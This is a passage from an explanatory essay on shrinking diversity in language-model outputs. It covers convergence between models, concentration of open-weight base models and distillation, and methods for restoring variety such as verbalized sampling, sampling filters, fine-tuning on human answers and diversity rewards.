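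Suppose the distance within models had earlier been 0.121 and the separation had been the same. The distance between models would then have been 0.196. The fall to 0.176 would be a 10% drop, the same percentage that Qiu's team found between 2024 and 2026, but the models' typical answers would not have moved any closer together.

Patel and colleagues took only one answer per prompt from each model, so their data cannot distinguish convergence between models from repetition within each model. Since the 15 open models did become more repetitive, repetition probably explains some of the decline. Pooled diversity falls in either case, but the best remedy may differ. If models are becoming more repetitive while their typical answers stay different from each other, widening each model's output would restore the lost variety, but if those typical answers are converging, the pool needs models with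 different ones.

### More facts, but fewer than a web search

By contrast, Wright and colleagues found that newer models generally made more varied factual claims than older ones. They used the measure described at the start, the effective number of claims, to compare 27 models from late 2022 to 2025 on 155 topics. The topics included general subjects, such as democracy, as well as people and events from 12 countries. The trend held for OpenAI's models and the open-weight Llama and Gemma families, but not for Qwen, which is also open-weight. Gemma 3 and GPT-5 showed the largest gains over their predecessors.

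Larger models made less varied claims. The effective number of claims was about 24% higher for small models than for medium-sized ones, and about 20% lower for large models. Wright's team suggests that large models memorize more, which concentrates their answers. Another possibility is that small models invent more claims, which would raise their number because the method counts false claims as well as true ones.

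All 27 models produced less varied claims than a simple web search. The top Google results, up to 40 per topic, averaged an effective number of 3,110 claims, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. The true gap is probably larger, because the web pages captured a smaller share of what a search could find than the sampled answers did of what the models could say. Letting models draw on retrieved web pages raised their effective number of claims by about 70% on average.

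Wright's team scored each model separately, while the search results came from many authors. The comparison therefore applies to a person who replaces search with one chatbot. It doesn't measure how close several models combined would come to the web's variety.

There is some reason to expect that different models would share gaps. For eight countries, the researchers checked the models' claims about local people and events against Wikipedia in English and in a local language. The claims matched the English pages significantly better for five countries and the local-language pages significantly better for none. The prompts were in English, which may partly explain the result. But if most models learn about a country from English sources, adding another such model will not supply information found only in local sources.

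The increase in varied claims does not contradict the increase in repetition, because the two studies prompted the models differently. Qiu's team asked each question at least 30 times in the same words, while Wright's team asked about each topic in 200 different ways, such as requesting an essay. A newer model may be able to state more facts and use different ones in an essay than in a speech, yet write almost the same essay every time.

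The other apparent conflict, between falling embedding distance and rising sentence-level distance, arises mostly because the two measures capture different levels of detail. Newer models from different developers seem to give answers with the same general content but more variation in specific points, length and wording. This variation is more useful to someone who reads several answers for extra details than to someone looking for a different approach.

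Schaeffer and colleagues sorted metaphors by idea at a single date, but none of these studies sorted answers by idea and tracked the ideas over time. It is therefore unclear whether a second model is more or less likely to produce a new idea now than in 2023.

### Why these trends say little about open release

Open-weight models spread during the same years, but developers also made many other changes, such as training larger models, using more machine-generated data and relying more on reinforcement learning. Any of these could have changed how similar the models are. Patel and colleagues include both open and closed models but report a single trend for all of them. The 15 models that Qiu's team followed were all open, so there is no closed group to compare them with.

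Post-training can make two models more alike even when the number of publicly available models stays the same. Qiu's team compared Olmo 3 with Tülu 3 after each stage of training. The embedding distance between them was 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. Sentence-level and word-level measures also showed convergence. The same institute trained both models, so the convergence may be stronger than it would be between models from rival developers. Some of it probably comes from each model becoming more repetitive.

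Qiao and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation that also does not depend on whether the models are open. They prove that two models will behave similarly if both closely fit their training targets, the targets are similar, and the training covers the kinds of prompt in the test. They present this as only one possible explanation for the trend.

Open release could in principle increase or reduce diversity among models. It lets small groups, some with unusual data or aims, build models they could never afford to train from scratch, but it also makes copying easier. Developers can distil closed models too, so evidence that distillation had made models alike would not by itself be evidence that open release reduces diversity.

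A better test would compare the trend for pairs of open models with the trend for pairs of closed models from the same period. Researchers could also check whether other developers' new models move towards a popular open model after its release, and whether the models built on it move further than the others.

### An experiment with one to sixteen models

In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) set the number of models themselves rather than relying on history. They studied model collapse, which can occur when models train repeatedly on text written by models. Model collapse differs from mode collapse, but the study bears on the common claim that a world with many models is less likely to lose knowledge than a world with one.

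Each run of the experiment began with 1, 2, 4 or 16 identical copies of a small pretrained model, either OPT-125M or GPT-2, both of which have about 125 million parameters. Every run used about 800,000 tokens of Wikipedia text in total, divided equally among the copies, so a single model received all of it and each of 16 models received about 50,000 tokens.

After training on its share, each model generated continuations of 128-token passages from that share, each as long as the passage it followed. The researchers combined and shuffled all the continuations, then divided them equally among the models as training data for the next round. They ran ten rounds in total. In the main version, only the first round used human text for training.

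At every round, Hodel and West tested how well the models predicted Wikipedia text outside their training data. They measured this with perplexity, the exponential of the average of −ln p, where p is the probability a model gives to each token that comes next. A perplexity of 40 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens. Like the effective number, perplexity turns a logarithmic quantity into a count, but a lower perplexity is better.

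The single model did best in the first round and then deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 started much worse but improved over time. Hodel and West chose the best number of models by averaging perplexity over all rounds up to a given point. One model was best for up to three rounds with OPT-125M and up to two with GPT-2. Over ten rounds, four were best for both OPT-125M and GPT-2. When they extended the OPT-125M runs to 20 rounds, the best number kept rising.

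Splitting the data among too many models leaves each with little knowledge at the start. When 16 models were each trained on a sixteenth of the text, their later improvement did not make up for this within ten rounds. With OPT-350M, a larger model, the improvement was enough to make up for the poor start. A single OPT-350M collapsed faster than the single smaller model, and the best number of models over ten rounds rose from four to 16.

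### Why the best number grows with the rounds

Hodel and West argue that training data help a model if they are closer to real text than the model's own output is, and harm it if they are further away. A single model that trains on its own output learns nothing new and relearns its own errors. In a group, each model also receives text from others that trained on different parts of Wikipedia, and some of that text can correct its errors or fill its gaps.

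A single model has an advantage because it has more human text in the first round. Retraining adds damage in every later round, so this initial advantage shrinks relative to the total damage. The best number of models therefore increases with the number of rounds.

Several checks support the idea that differences between the models matter more than their number. Adding a second identical copy, also trained on the full dataset, did not prevent collapse. Two models trained on different parts of the data did better than two trained on the same part. OPT-125M paired with GPT-2 also did better than two copies of either model, even though all the models were fine-tuned on the same data.

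Hodel and West also trained one fresh copy of OPT-125M on text from the single-model run and another on text from the 16-model run. The two copies ended with similar perplexity, so the 16-model text was not simply better training data for any model. This fits the argument that the text's value depends on what a model has already learned. It also means that a new model trained on the output of many models may gain less than the main result suggests.

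Hodel and West also argue that once the data have become harmful, a small share does less damage than a large one. This part of their explanation looks weaker, because a single model's performance changed little when they varied how much text it trained on. The exchange of text between different models therefore seems to matter more than the size of each share.

The main result held under two changes that made the setting more realistic. Replacing 10% of the generated text with human text in every round helped the single model most, which reduced the advantage of a group, but the best number of models still rose over time in a similar way. Making the models' output more random also had little effect on the best number.

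### How far real open-weight models resemble the experiment

Real developers each collect as much text as they can rather than dividing it among themselves, so their collections overlap heavily. This avoids the drawbacks of training on a small share, but it also removes the main source of difference between models in the experiment. The check with two identical copies is the closest match to a new open-weight model that repeats an existing recipe, and the extra model did not prevent collapse in that check. The pair of OPT-125M and GPT-2 is a better match for models that developers pretrained separately. That result is more encouraging, but it covers only two old and very small models.

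Hodel and West also set diversity by definition. They use the effective number but treat all models as completely distinct and equally weighted, so 16 models count as 16. But the 16 began as identical copies and were trained on random parts of the same encyclopedia, so they must have had a lot in common. On the web, popular models also produce much more text than obscure ones, which would lower the effective number further.

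Hodel and West's models also had no training as assistants, so the experiment doesn't directly test narrowing caused by SFT, preference optimization or RLVR. It measures how well models predict Wikipedia, not how many good answers they give to an open question. A group of models could retain rare facts and still compare time to a river whenever asked for a metaphor about time.

Exchanging text may also reduce the differences between models that make the exchange valuable. Hodel and West measured how widely the models' perplexity scores varied across passages, which they treat as a sign of diversity. The spread was wider in larger groups, but in every group it was narrower at the end of the ten rounds than at the beginning. This suggests that the models became more alike even though their number stayed the same. If real developers keep training on each other's outputs without also bringing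 in new material, their models could become more alike too.

Hodel and West therefore propose that governments require more information about training data, monitor how similar models are, and subsidize specialized models that use less common data or serve minority communities. Open release could help with the first two, since outsiders can study a model more easily when they have its weights, and more easily still when they have its data. It does much less to ensure that specialized models get built, because a group that fine-tunes a popular open model on a popular set of instructions adds another model but little of the independent knowledge that made additional models useful in the experiment.

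## How many independent sources the open-weight supply has

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, now hosts more than two million of them. Many are adaptations or compressed copies of other people's models, so the number of independent sources must be much smaller. If each model had been built independently, it would be surprising if they all narrowed to the same answers.

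Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that open release adds variety. The developer of a closed model decides how it should behave for everyone who uses it, but anyone who has a model's weights can change its behaviour, for example by fine-tuning it on their own data. Open models may therefore lead to more varied behaviour in the products built on them, which would reduce the harm from algorithmic monoculture. This argument is about adapting existing models rather than training new ones, which costs far more. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices.

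The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) also favours open release but argues that releasing weights is not enough. If developers keep their data and code private, the people who build on their models inherit decisions they cannot fully examine or change. About 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads on Hugging Face.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) says in *Competition, Innovation, and Research* that open models could disrupt a monoculture by giving businesses alternatives to the leading companies' closed models, but that an open model could create its own monoculture if enough people adopt it. NTIA also warns that open weights may make the market look more competitive than it is, because a few companies still control most of the computing power and skilled staff. That warning is about competition between companies,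 but models' answers could similarly look more varied than they are.

Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* argues that even systems built on different models can form a monoculture if developers train those models on similar data with similar methods. The article does not test this claim or discuss open release. If the claim is right, counting base models will still overstate the number of independent sources.

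### Who makes open models

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyses Hugging Face's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025. To limit the effect of automated downloads, it counts at most one download per user per day and leaves out models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 models had 2.2 billion downloads in total.

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together received 40% to 60% of downloads. By 2025 their share was marginal, while the share of developers outside the top 20 had grown from 20% to over 50%. For this comparison, Longpre and colleagues credited downloads of an adapted model to the developer of its base model, so hobbyists uploading new versions of big companies' models do not fully explain the change, at least where a model's base is recorded.

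This is good evidence that more people now make open models that others use, but much of it concerns models other than chatbots. Among the most popular models, those that generate text received only about 20% of downloads in 2025. Image generators and models that classify or embed text received more than twice as many. The shift away from large companies sped up after the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that thousands of people adapted to particular artistic styles. Those adaptations add variety to images but not to text.

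Concentration began to rise again in 2025. Among models less than a year old, those from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team received 14% of downloads, which Longpre and colleagues describe as a possible new consolidation.

The most popular account that year, lmstudio-community, received 16.4% of downloads by repackaging other developers' models to run more efficiently. Together with two similar groups, comfy and mlx-community, it accounted for over 22%. Much of this work is quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory and make large models affordable to run. A compressed copy of Qwen should answer most questions much as the original does, so counting developers overstates the number of independent sources.

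### How many bases they build on

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers about 1,500 leading open language models and uses Hugging Face's records to identify which ones people were building on. Its count of derivatives includes fine-tuned models and adapters (small sets of extra weights) but excludes common kinds of repackaged copies and anything with five or fewer downloads.

Qwen was the base for 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Llama's share fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026. Google's Gemma averaged about 10% between May 2025 and March 2026.

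These figures look very different from the 14% that Longpre and colleagues found for DeepSeek and Qwen together, but the two studies counted different things. Longpre and colleagues counted downloads of every kind of model, including image generators, and credited repackaged copies of Qwen to whoever repackaged them. Their figure also covers an earlier period, ending in August 2025.

Lambert and Brand do not calculate an effective number of bases, but their shares are enough for a rough estimate. Suppose Gemma's share in February 2026 was the 10% it averaged over the longer period. That leaves 10% for all other bases, and counting them as one gives

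H = −(0.69 × ln 0.69) − (0.11 × ln 0.11) − 2 × (0.10 × ln 0.10) ≈ 0.26 + 0.24 + 0.46 = 0.96

exp(0.96) ≈ 2.6

The new derivatives' origins were therefore only as varied as if developers had chosen equally often among two or three bases. Counting the remaining 10% as one base understates the effective number, but not by much. It would be 3.3 if ten bases shared that 10% equally, and 4.1 if a hundred did.

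The choice of month makes a bigger difference. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February 2026, which may have raised Qwen's share for a while. Lambert and Brand put its share over the longer period at 40% or more. The table shows how much the estimate changes if Qwen had only 40% and Llama and Gemma had 10% each.

| Qwen's share of new derivatives | Effective number if all other bases count as one | Effective number if ten other bases share the rest equally |
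|---|---|---|
| 69% | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 40% | 3.3 | 8.3 |

Eight equally popular base models could supply a good deal of variety if their most common answers differed. But if they all usually produce the same metaphor, such as the river, the extra models will mostly add rare metaphors.

The estimate treats each family as a single base, although Qwen3 alone includes 66 models. Some of these may differ usefully, since Wenger and Kenett found almost as much variation among the Llama versions they tested as among models from different developers. However, neither group varied much. The estimate also counts every derivative equally, regardless of how often it has been downloaded.

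The most popular base has changed quickly. Mistral, a French company, supplied the base for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023, before Llama and then Qwen overtook it. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall released weights, so the older models remain available. Someone who wants varied bases can therefore use older models as well as the current favourites, provided that the older ones, which are often less capable, are good enough for the task.

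### How far derivatives move from their parents

A few base models could still produce varied models if people adapted them in very different ways. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) looked for signs of this in records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They drew family trees that connect each base model to the models derived from it, directly or through other derivatives.

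One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 146 descendants. Of the base model's 18 direct children, 13 are quantized copies and five are fine-tuned models. Most of the first generation was therefore made to run the model with less memory, not to change how it answers.

Laufer and colleagues compared the metadata of models across the site, including licences, languages and intended tasks, to measure how much related models resemble each other. As expected, related models had more in common than random pairs. More surprisingly, two models fine-tuned from the same parent were usually more like each other than like the parent.

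Random changes would make a model more similar to its parent than to its siblings. If each child differed from its parent in a random 20% of traits, it would share 80% of its traits with the parent but only about 64% with a sibling, because the siblings' changes would mostly differ. Siblings can be more similar to each other than to their parent only if people who adapt the same model often make the same changes.

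Base models often list many languages, while their derivatives tend to list fewer and to keep English. Licences also shift consistently from restrictive towards permissive. The description that developers publish with a derivative is about half as long as the one for the model it was built from.

Adaptation by many separate people therefore doesn't guarantee variety. Fine-tuning can still change a model's answers considerably, but the study can't show how often, because it compared labels rather than answers. Two models with identical labels could write very different stories. Some of the resemblance between labels may also come from shared software, since about 30% of derivatives' descriptions contain wording such as "automatically generated". A derivative that lists only English may still handle its parent's other languages.

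### Why models with different bases can still be alike

Two developers who each train a base model from scratch count as two sources in a family tree of models. These sources may not be fully independent, because both developers can train on the same web text, the same post-training data or answers from the same model.

Web text can make models alike even if no page appears in both training sets. Suppose 60% of the metaphors for time on the web involve rivers, and two developers each collect 10,000 of these metaphors at random, with none in common. Rivers will almost certainly make up between 58% and 62% of each collection, so both models will learn rivers as the most common metaphor. But a fact that appears on only one page can easily end up in one collection and not the other, which may be why Hodel and West's models could fill each other's gaps after training on separate parts of Wikipedia.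 To get a model that uses a different metaphor most often, a developer would need a different kind of text, not just more pages of the same kind.

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) reports that sharing training data appeared to worsen outcome homogenization, in which the same people get bad results from many different systems. This is only indirect evidence about open-ended answers, because the work predates today's chatbots and concerns decisions about people. Overlapping or similar web text is a plausible explanation for the favourite metaphors that Fortier and colleagues' three base models shared, but their experiment did not vary the pretraining data.

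A direct test would check whether models give more similar answers when their developers' datasets overlap more. Outsiders can rarely run this test because most developers don't publish enough information about their data. Longpre and colleagues report that models with disclosed and available training data made up 79% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

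Shared post-training data could make models with different pretraining more alike. Small groups that cannot afford to collect their own instructions and preference ratings can download a public dataset, and those that use the same one train their models towards the same example answers. The best evidence so far is from Qiu and colleagues, who found that Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 converged during post-training at the same institute, although nobody varied the shared data to isolate its effect.

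The Allen Institute published Olmo 3's training data, which let researchers trace where the model lost its variety. But other developers can also train on that data and end up with similar models.

Distillation has the most direct effect. Suppose a teacher model gives answer y with probability t(y), and the student gives it with probability s(y). Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers tries to minimize

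−Σ t(y) ln s(y)

This sum is smallest when s(y) equals t(y) for every answer. That solution doesn't depend on the student's base model, so with enough data and training, students built on different bases would all end up with the teacher's most likely answers. In practice, training stops earlier and the base still has some influence, as it did in Fortier and colleagues' experiments with a handful of examples.

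Mixing in other data weakens a teacher model's influence on its student. If the teacher compares time to a river in 80% of its answers, a student that copies it perfectly will do the same. If half of the training examples come from people who use the river in only 20% of their answers, the student's target rate falls to 50%. A developer can therefore use a popular teacher without adopting all of its habits, but needs a substantial supply of different answers.

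Distillation between developers does happen. DeepSeek trained Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its own R1 and released the results. By May 2026 people had downloaded the 32-billion-parameter Qwen version 24.7 million times and the 70-billion-parameter Llama version 4.6 million times, according to Lambert and Brand. A family tree places these two models under different base models, although both learned from R1.

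Similarly, the Allen Institute trained its own base model for Olmo 3 but fine-tuned it on answers from other developers' models, including OpenAI's GPT. Closed models can therefore influence the open supply too. Because of such links, even a careful estimate of the effective number of bases may be too high.

It is harder to say how common distillation is. Longpre and colleagues found that models described as distilled had not become a larger share of downloads. They also found that instruction tuning and RLHF had become more common, and note that both often use a larger model as a teacher. Developers also have little reason to advertise that they trained on a competitor's answers. The similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o could come from distillation or from shared web text.

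Some open models draw on different material. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori from recordings that remain under the communities' control. A Swiss public consortium has trained a national language model and released its weights, data and code. If people use them, projects like these are more likely to add independent knowledge than another fine-tuned version of Qwen.

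### Available models and models in use

In August 2026, open-weight models processed 56% of the tokens on Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026). The Open Source Initiative cites an estimate of 20% from Mozilla's report. Platforms attract different customers, so neither figure represents all AI users.

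Which developer dominates depends on the measure of use. The table's last row comes from OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, which cover another service that connects developers to many models. The other rows come from Lambert and Brand. The 46% and 62% are calculated from the published totals.

| Measure | Period | Leading developer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New derivatives of open language models | February 2026 | Alibaba (Qwen) | 69% |
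| Downloads of leading open language models | To March 2026 | Alibaba (Qwen) | 46% |
| Downloads of open models with at least 250 billion parameters | To 2026 | DeepSeek | 47% |
| Tokens processed by OpenRouter's ten most used models, open and closed | Week to 7 December 2026 | DeepSeek | 62% |

Qwen's lead comes largely from small models, which are cheap to run and adapt. People are more likely to use very large models through a hosting service, which can serve thousands of customers from a single download. No Qwen model was among the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December, so counting derivatives alone would miss the models that dominated there.

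OpenRouter's top ten models came from eight developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Weighted by use, the effective number of developers was 3.9, because two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 90.8 trillion of the top ten's roughly 147 trillion tokens. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) put the whole platform's total at 210 trillion tokens for the week to 22 November. If that total was similar two weeks later, when the top-ten figures were recorded, the two DeepSeek models processed about 43% of it.

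Users can abandon a leading model quickly. Among the open models in OpenRouter's monthly top ten, Meta's share of tokens fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August. Xiaomi released a new model in December 2025 and had 27% by January 2026. A developer with a distinctive new model could therefore reach many people within weeks. But if most users switch to the same new model at once, the leader changes without any increase in the variety of models in use.

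Longpre and colleagues chose not to rely on OpenRouter because its customers and selection of models are limited, and because it overrepresents models that are hard to get elsewhere. Download counts are also an imperfect measure, since automated software can fetch the same model repeatedly while a company may download it once and use it for years. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all the available measures of adoption "incredibly imprecise".

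Public records also miss many private derivatives. Lambert reports that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for businesses, says it processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day with models its customers have customized. That is more than 280 trillion a week, which exceeds OpenRouter's entire volume in late November. Many of these models probably never appear on Hugging Face. Companies may have trained them on internal data that was never used to train a public model, which would make them a valuable source of variety. They could also be narrow adaptations of the same few bases for tasks such as customer service, and we can't tell which from token counts.

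## What access to a model's weights lets people do about narrow output

Even if most open models come from a few base models, people could get more variety by widening each model's output. Some methods need only a prompt, so they also work on closed models and are not a benefit of open release. Others need control over how the software samples tokens, and the most thorough need the weights.

### Asking for several answers at once

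Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for a joke about coffee and got the same joke from all three. Their remedy, verbalized sampling, is to ask for several answers together with their probabilities. For the time metaphor, a shortened version of the prompt would be:

> Generate five possible responses to the request below, with a probability for each. Sample at random from the full distribution. Request: write a metaphor about time.

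The reasoning is that a collapsed model has a most likely response to every prompt, but that response depends on the request. A request for one metaphor will most likely produce the river, while a request for several with probabilities will produce a whole set, and a set of five rivers would be implausible. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that this set roughly matches the distribution the model learned in pretraining. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 for US states with probabilities, the probabilities it gave, averaged over ten trials, came close to the states' frequencies in a large pretraining dataset, whereas ordinary prompts kept producing California and Texas.

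Verbalized sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the embedding diversity of ordinary prompts on poems, stories and jokes. People also saw more variety, as the table shows. They rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per prompt | Five answers per prompt | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
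| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain comes from asking for a list. The probabilities matter more for poems and stories.

Verbalized sampling also recovers much of the diversity that post-training removes. On the poem task, the base model behind the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 had a diversity of 45.4%. After DPO, diversity was 10.8% with ordinary prompts and about 30% with verbalized sampling, or two thirds of the base model's level. This counts against the conclusion Karouzos and colleagues drew from Olmo 3, that changes at the time of use cannot fix the collapse on their own, because a prompt can apparently fix much of it.

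The extra variety was useful in at least one test. Zhang, Yu and colleagues generated sets of 1,000 mathematics questions and fine-tuned small Qwen models on them. The models' average accuracy fell from 32.8% to 30.6% with questions from ordinary prompts, but rose to 34.3% with questions generated as plain lists and to 36.1% with questions from verbalized sampling.

In smaller models, the variety came with lower quality. It is also limited because a model can repeat a set of answers just as it repeats a metaphor, so asking again may produce much the same five.

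*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that verbalized sampling, which asks for answers along with their probabilities, had little advantage over asking for every possible answer in one list. Each method's score was the total quality of its distinct answers as a percentage of the highest possible total. With 50 answers to each open-ended prompt, GPT-4o scored 11.0% with the plain list and 7.3% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.0% and 9.1%. On simple questions with a fixed set of answers, adding probabilities to the list prompt helped Llama slightly and hurt GPT-4o. Asking for many answers at once seems to matter more than asking for their probabilities, at least for short answers.

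Asking for a long list of answers increases variety but lowers quality. When a model was picked at random for each prompt, asking for a full list instead of one answer at a time doubled the number of distinct answers among 50, from 13.7 to 27.8. Average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 10, and in a related test the answers shrank to about a third of their length. Lists therefore work well for short answers, such as names for a cat, but poorly for short stories.

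### Why sampling settings recover so little

Anyone who runs a model on their own computer controls every sampling setting, including some that a commercial service may not offer. But these settings only reshape the probabilities the model computes, which are often extremely uneven. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly names Valparaíso, Chile, when asked for a random city.

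A higher temperature also makes nonsense more likely, sometimes much more. Suppose "river" has a probability of 79%, four other good words have 5% each, and 10,000 nonsense tokens share the last 1%. At a temperature of 2, the combined probability of the nonsense tokens rises to 85%.

Filters are meant to solve this. A popular one, min-p, discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. With the fraction at 0.1 and the temperature at 2, min-p removes all the nonsense in this example and leaves "river" at 50% and the four good alternatives at about 12.5% each. At a temperature of 1, it would also remove those alternatives, since 5% is less than a tenth of 79%.

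The example works because every good word ranks above every bad one. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that real models often don't rank words this way. They had Qwen3.5-35B continue a story from many next tokens, as far down as rank 80,000, and used a judging model to decide whether each result made sense. Sensible tokens turned up far down the ranking among senseless ones, so any cut-off either lost good options or let in bad ones.

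Small losses also compound over a long answer. If a safe cut-off keeps 80% of the sensible continuations at each of ten branching points, the model can produce only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the sensible answers.

To see how much variety the filters miss, the researchers built a filter that kept only tokens the judge had rated sensible. It was practical only for the first two tokens of each answer. They compared it with ordinary filters set to give the most variety while keeping at least 80% of the output valid.

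| Filter | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| Top-p (keeps the likeliest tokens up to a set total probability) | 0.25 |
| Min-p | 0.29 |
| Top-k (keeps a fixed number of tokens) | 0.33 |
| Only tokens judged sensible | 0.40 |

Min-p produced about a quarter of the improvement that the judge's filter did, and top-k about half. The scores varied widely, so the ranking of the ordinary filters is uncertain.

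Changing the decoding method can sometimes work, though. When the task was to name a random US state, Llama 3.1 8B ranked all the valid tokens above the invalid ones. A filter given the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which ones they were, achieved full diversity without errors. The only difficulty was knowing where to cut off the ranking, and for a story nobody knows that in advance.

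### Going back to the base model

People with the weights can also avoid post-training by using the base model, if the developer released it. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", and a judging model labelled eight features of each, such as the setting, the genre and the main character's name. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger instruction-tuned models mostly wrote less varied ones, so the gap grew with size. Having the tuned models brainstorm first, or write several stories at once, generally reduced the gap but did not close it.

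The largest base models do best by this measure, but they are awkward to use. Many of their stories are poor or off topic, and in the Olmo 3 experiments a judging model nearly always chose the post-trained models' stories instead. A novelist looking for one unusual image can read through a hundred bad drafts, but an automated research system would need some way of finding the good ones.

A possible compromise is to combine a base model with its post-trained version. Springer and colleagues mention a method in which the two collaborate on an answer, trading some ability to follow instructions for diversity. A user could also take rough ideas from the base model and have the post-trained model write them up.

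### Fine-tuning on people's answers

Supervised fine-tuning on narrow examples can narrow a model's output, but fine-tuning can also widen it. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, from September 2026, Skobelev, Fithian and Han trained models to be as varied as a chosen group of people. They measure variety by the probability that two answers to the same prompt match, which is Σ p². For the river model this is 0.8² + 4 × 0.05² = 0.65. If people used the river 40% of the time and the same four alternatives 15% each, their figure would be 0.25, and the model would repeat itself 2.6 times as often as people agree with each other. The goal is a ratio of 1, and a model with a ratio below 1 is too varied.

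The researchers fine-tuned four small open-weight models from the Gemma and Qwen3.5 families on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a survey question. Before fine-tuning, three models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while Qwen3.5-2B was already fairly close to 1. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model was within 10% of the human level on every survey.

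On one survey, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose to 2.22 early in training before it recovered, so fine-tuning on only a few hundred varied examples may leave a model narrower than it was before.

On programming problems, both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did, and both Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four towards the human level, so the method corrects both too much variety and too little. The comparison included any program that Python could parse, even if it didn't solve the problem, so it doesn't show how fine-tuning affected correctness. Similarly, the survey ratio doesn't show whether a model favours the same answers as people, because its answers could match each other exactly as often as people's do and still be different from theirs.

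Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference between the model's and the target's matching probabilities is at most

√KL

where KL is the divergence of the model from the target distribution, the quantity that supervised fine-tuning tries to reduce. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.1 would take a divergence of 0.01 or less, so the model has to copy the data closely. The guarantee also works against variety if the data are narrow.

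Springer and colleagues confirmed in a controlled experiment that narrow examples make a narrow model. They fine-tuned models on sets of about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. With standard fine-tuning, fewer topics in the data meant fewer topics in the output. This is much more direct evidence than the Olmo 3 data, from which Karouzos and colleagues could only infer the effect.

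Finding the examples is the hard part. Survey archives hold answers from tens of thousands of people, but nobody has a comparable archive of metaphors about time.

### Keeping the variety of pretraining

Springer and colleagues propose a way to use narrow examples without copying their narrowness. They treat writing an answer as choosing what it will be about and then putting it into words:

P(answer) = Σ P(plan) × P(answer given plan)

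For a given prompt, a model's probability of producing a response is a sum over all possible plans. Each term multiplies the probability of a plan by the probability of the wording given that plan. Ordinary fine-tuning changes both factors. Annotation-anchored training tries to change only the wording and keep the range of plans that the model learned in pretraining.

To do this, they have another language model write short tags for each passage of the pretraining text, such as its topic, location and characters, and place the tags before the passage. The new model learns to predict both the tags and the text. During fine-tuning, each example answer also comes with tags, but the training software ignores the model's errors on almost all of these tags, which puts little direct pressure on the model to change the tags it produces. When a user asks for a story, the model first writes hidden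 tags, perhaps setting the story in Baghdad, and then writes a story that fits them.

The team pretrained its own models this way and fine-tuned them on Tülu 3's SFT data. The table shows the entropy of the labels a judging model assigned to the models' stories.

| Parameters | Base model | Standard fine-tuning | Annotation-anchored | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
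| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The cost was small. At 2.5 billion parameters, average accuracy on nine reasoning and knowledge tests was 62.3%, compared with 62.4% for standard fine-tuning.

Someone who downloads an ordinary base model can't get the full benefit, because the tags have to be present during pretraining. When Springer and colleagues added them only during fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter model avoided about 23% of the loss instead of 56%. A developer would have to pretrain a base model with the tags and release it. Anyone could then fine-tune it cheaply. The method also hasn't been tested on models of the size people commonly use.

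### Rewarding variety

Reinforcement learning can start from an ordinary released model. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called DARLING, which samples eight answers to a prompt and uses a classifier to decide which ones differ in substance. It then multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it.

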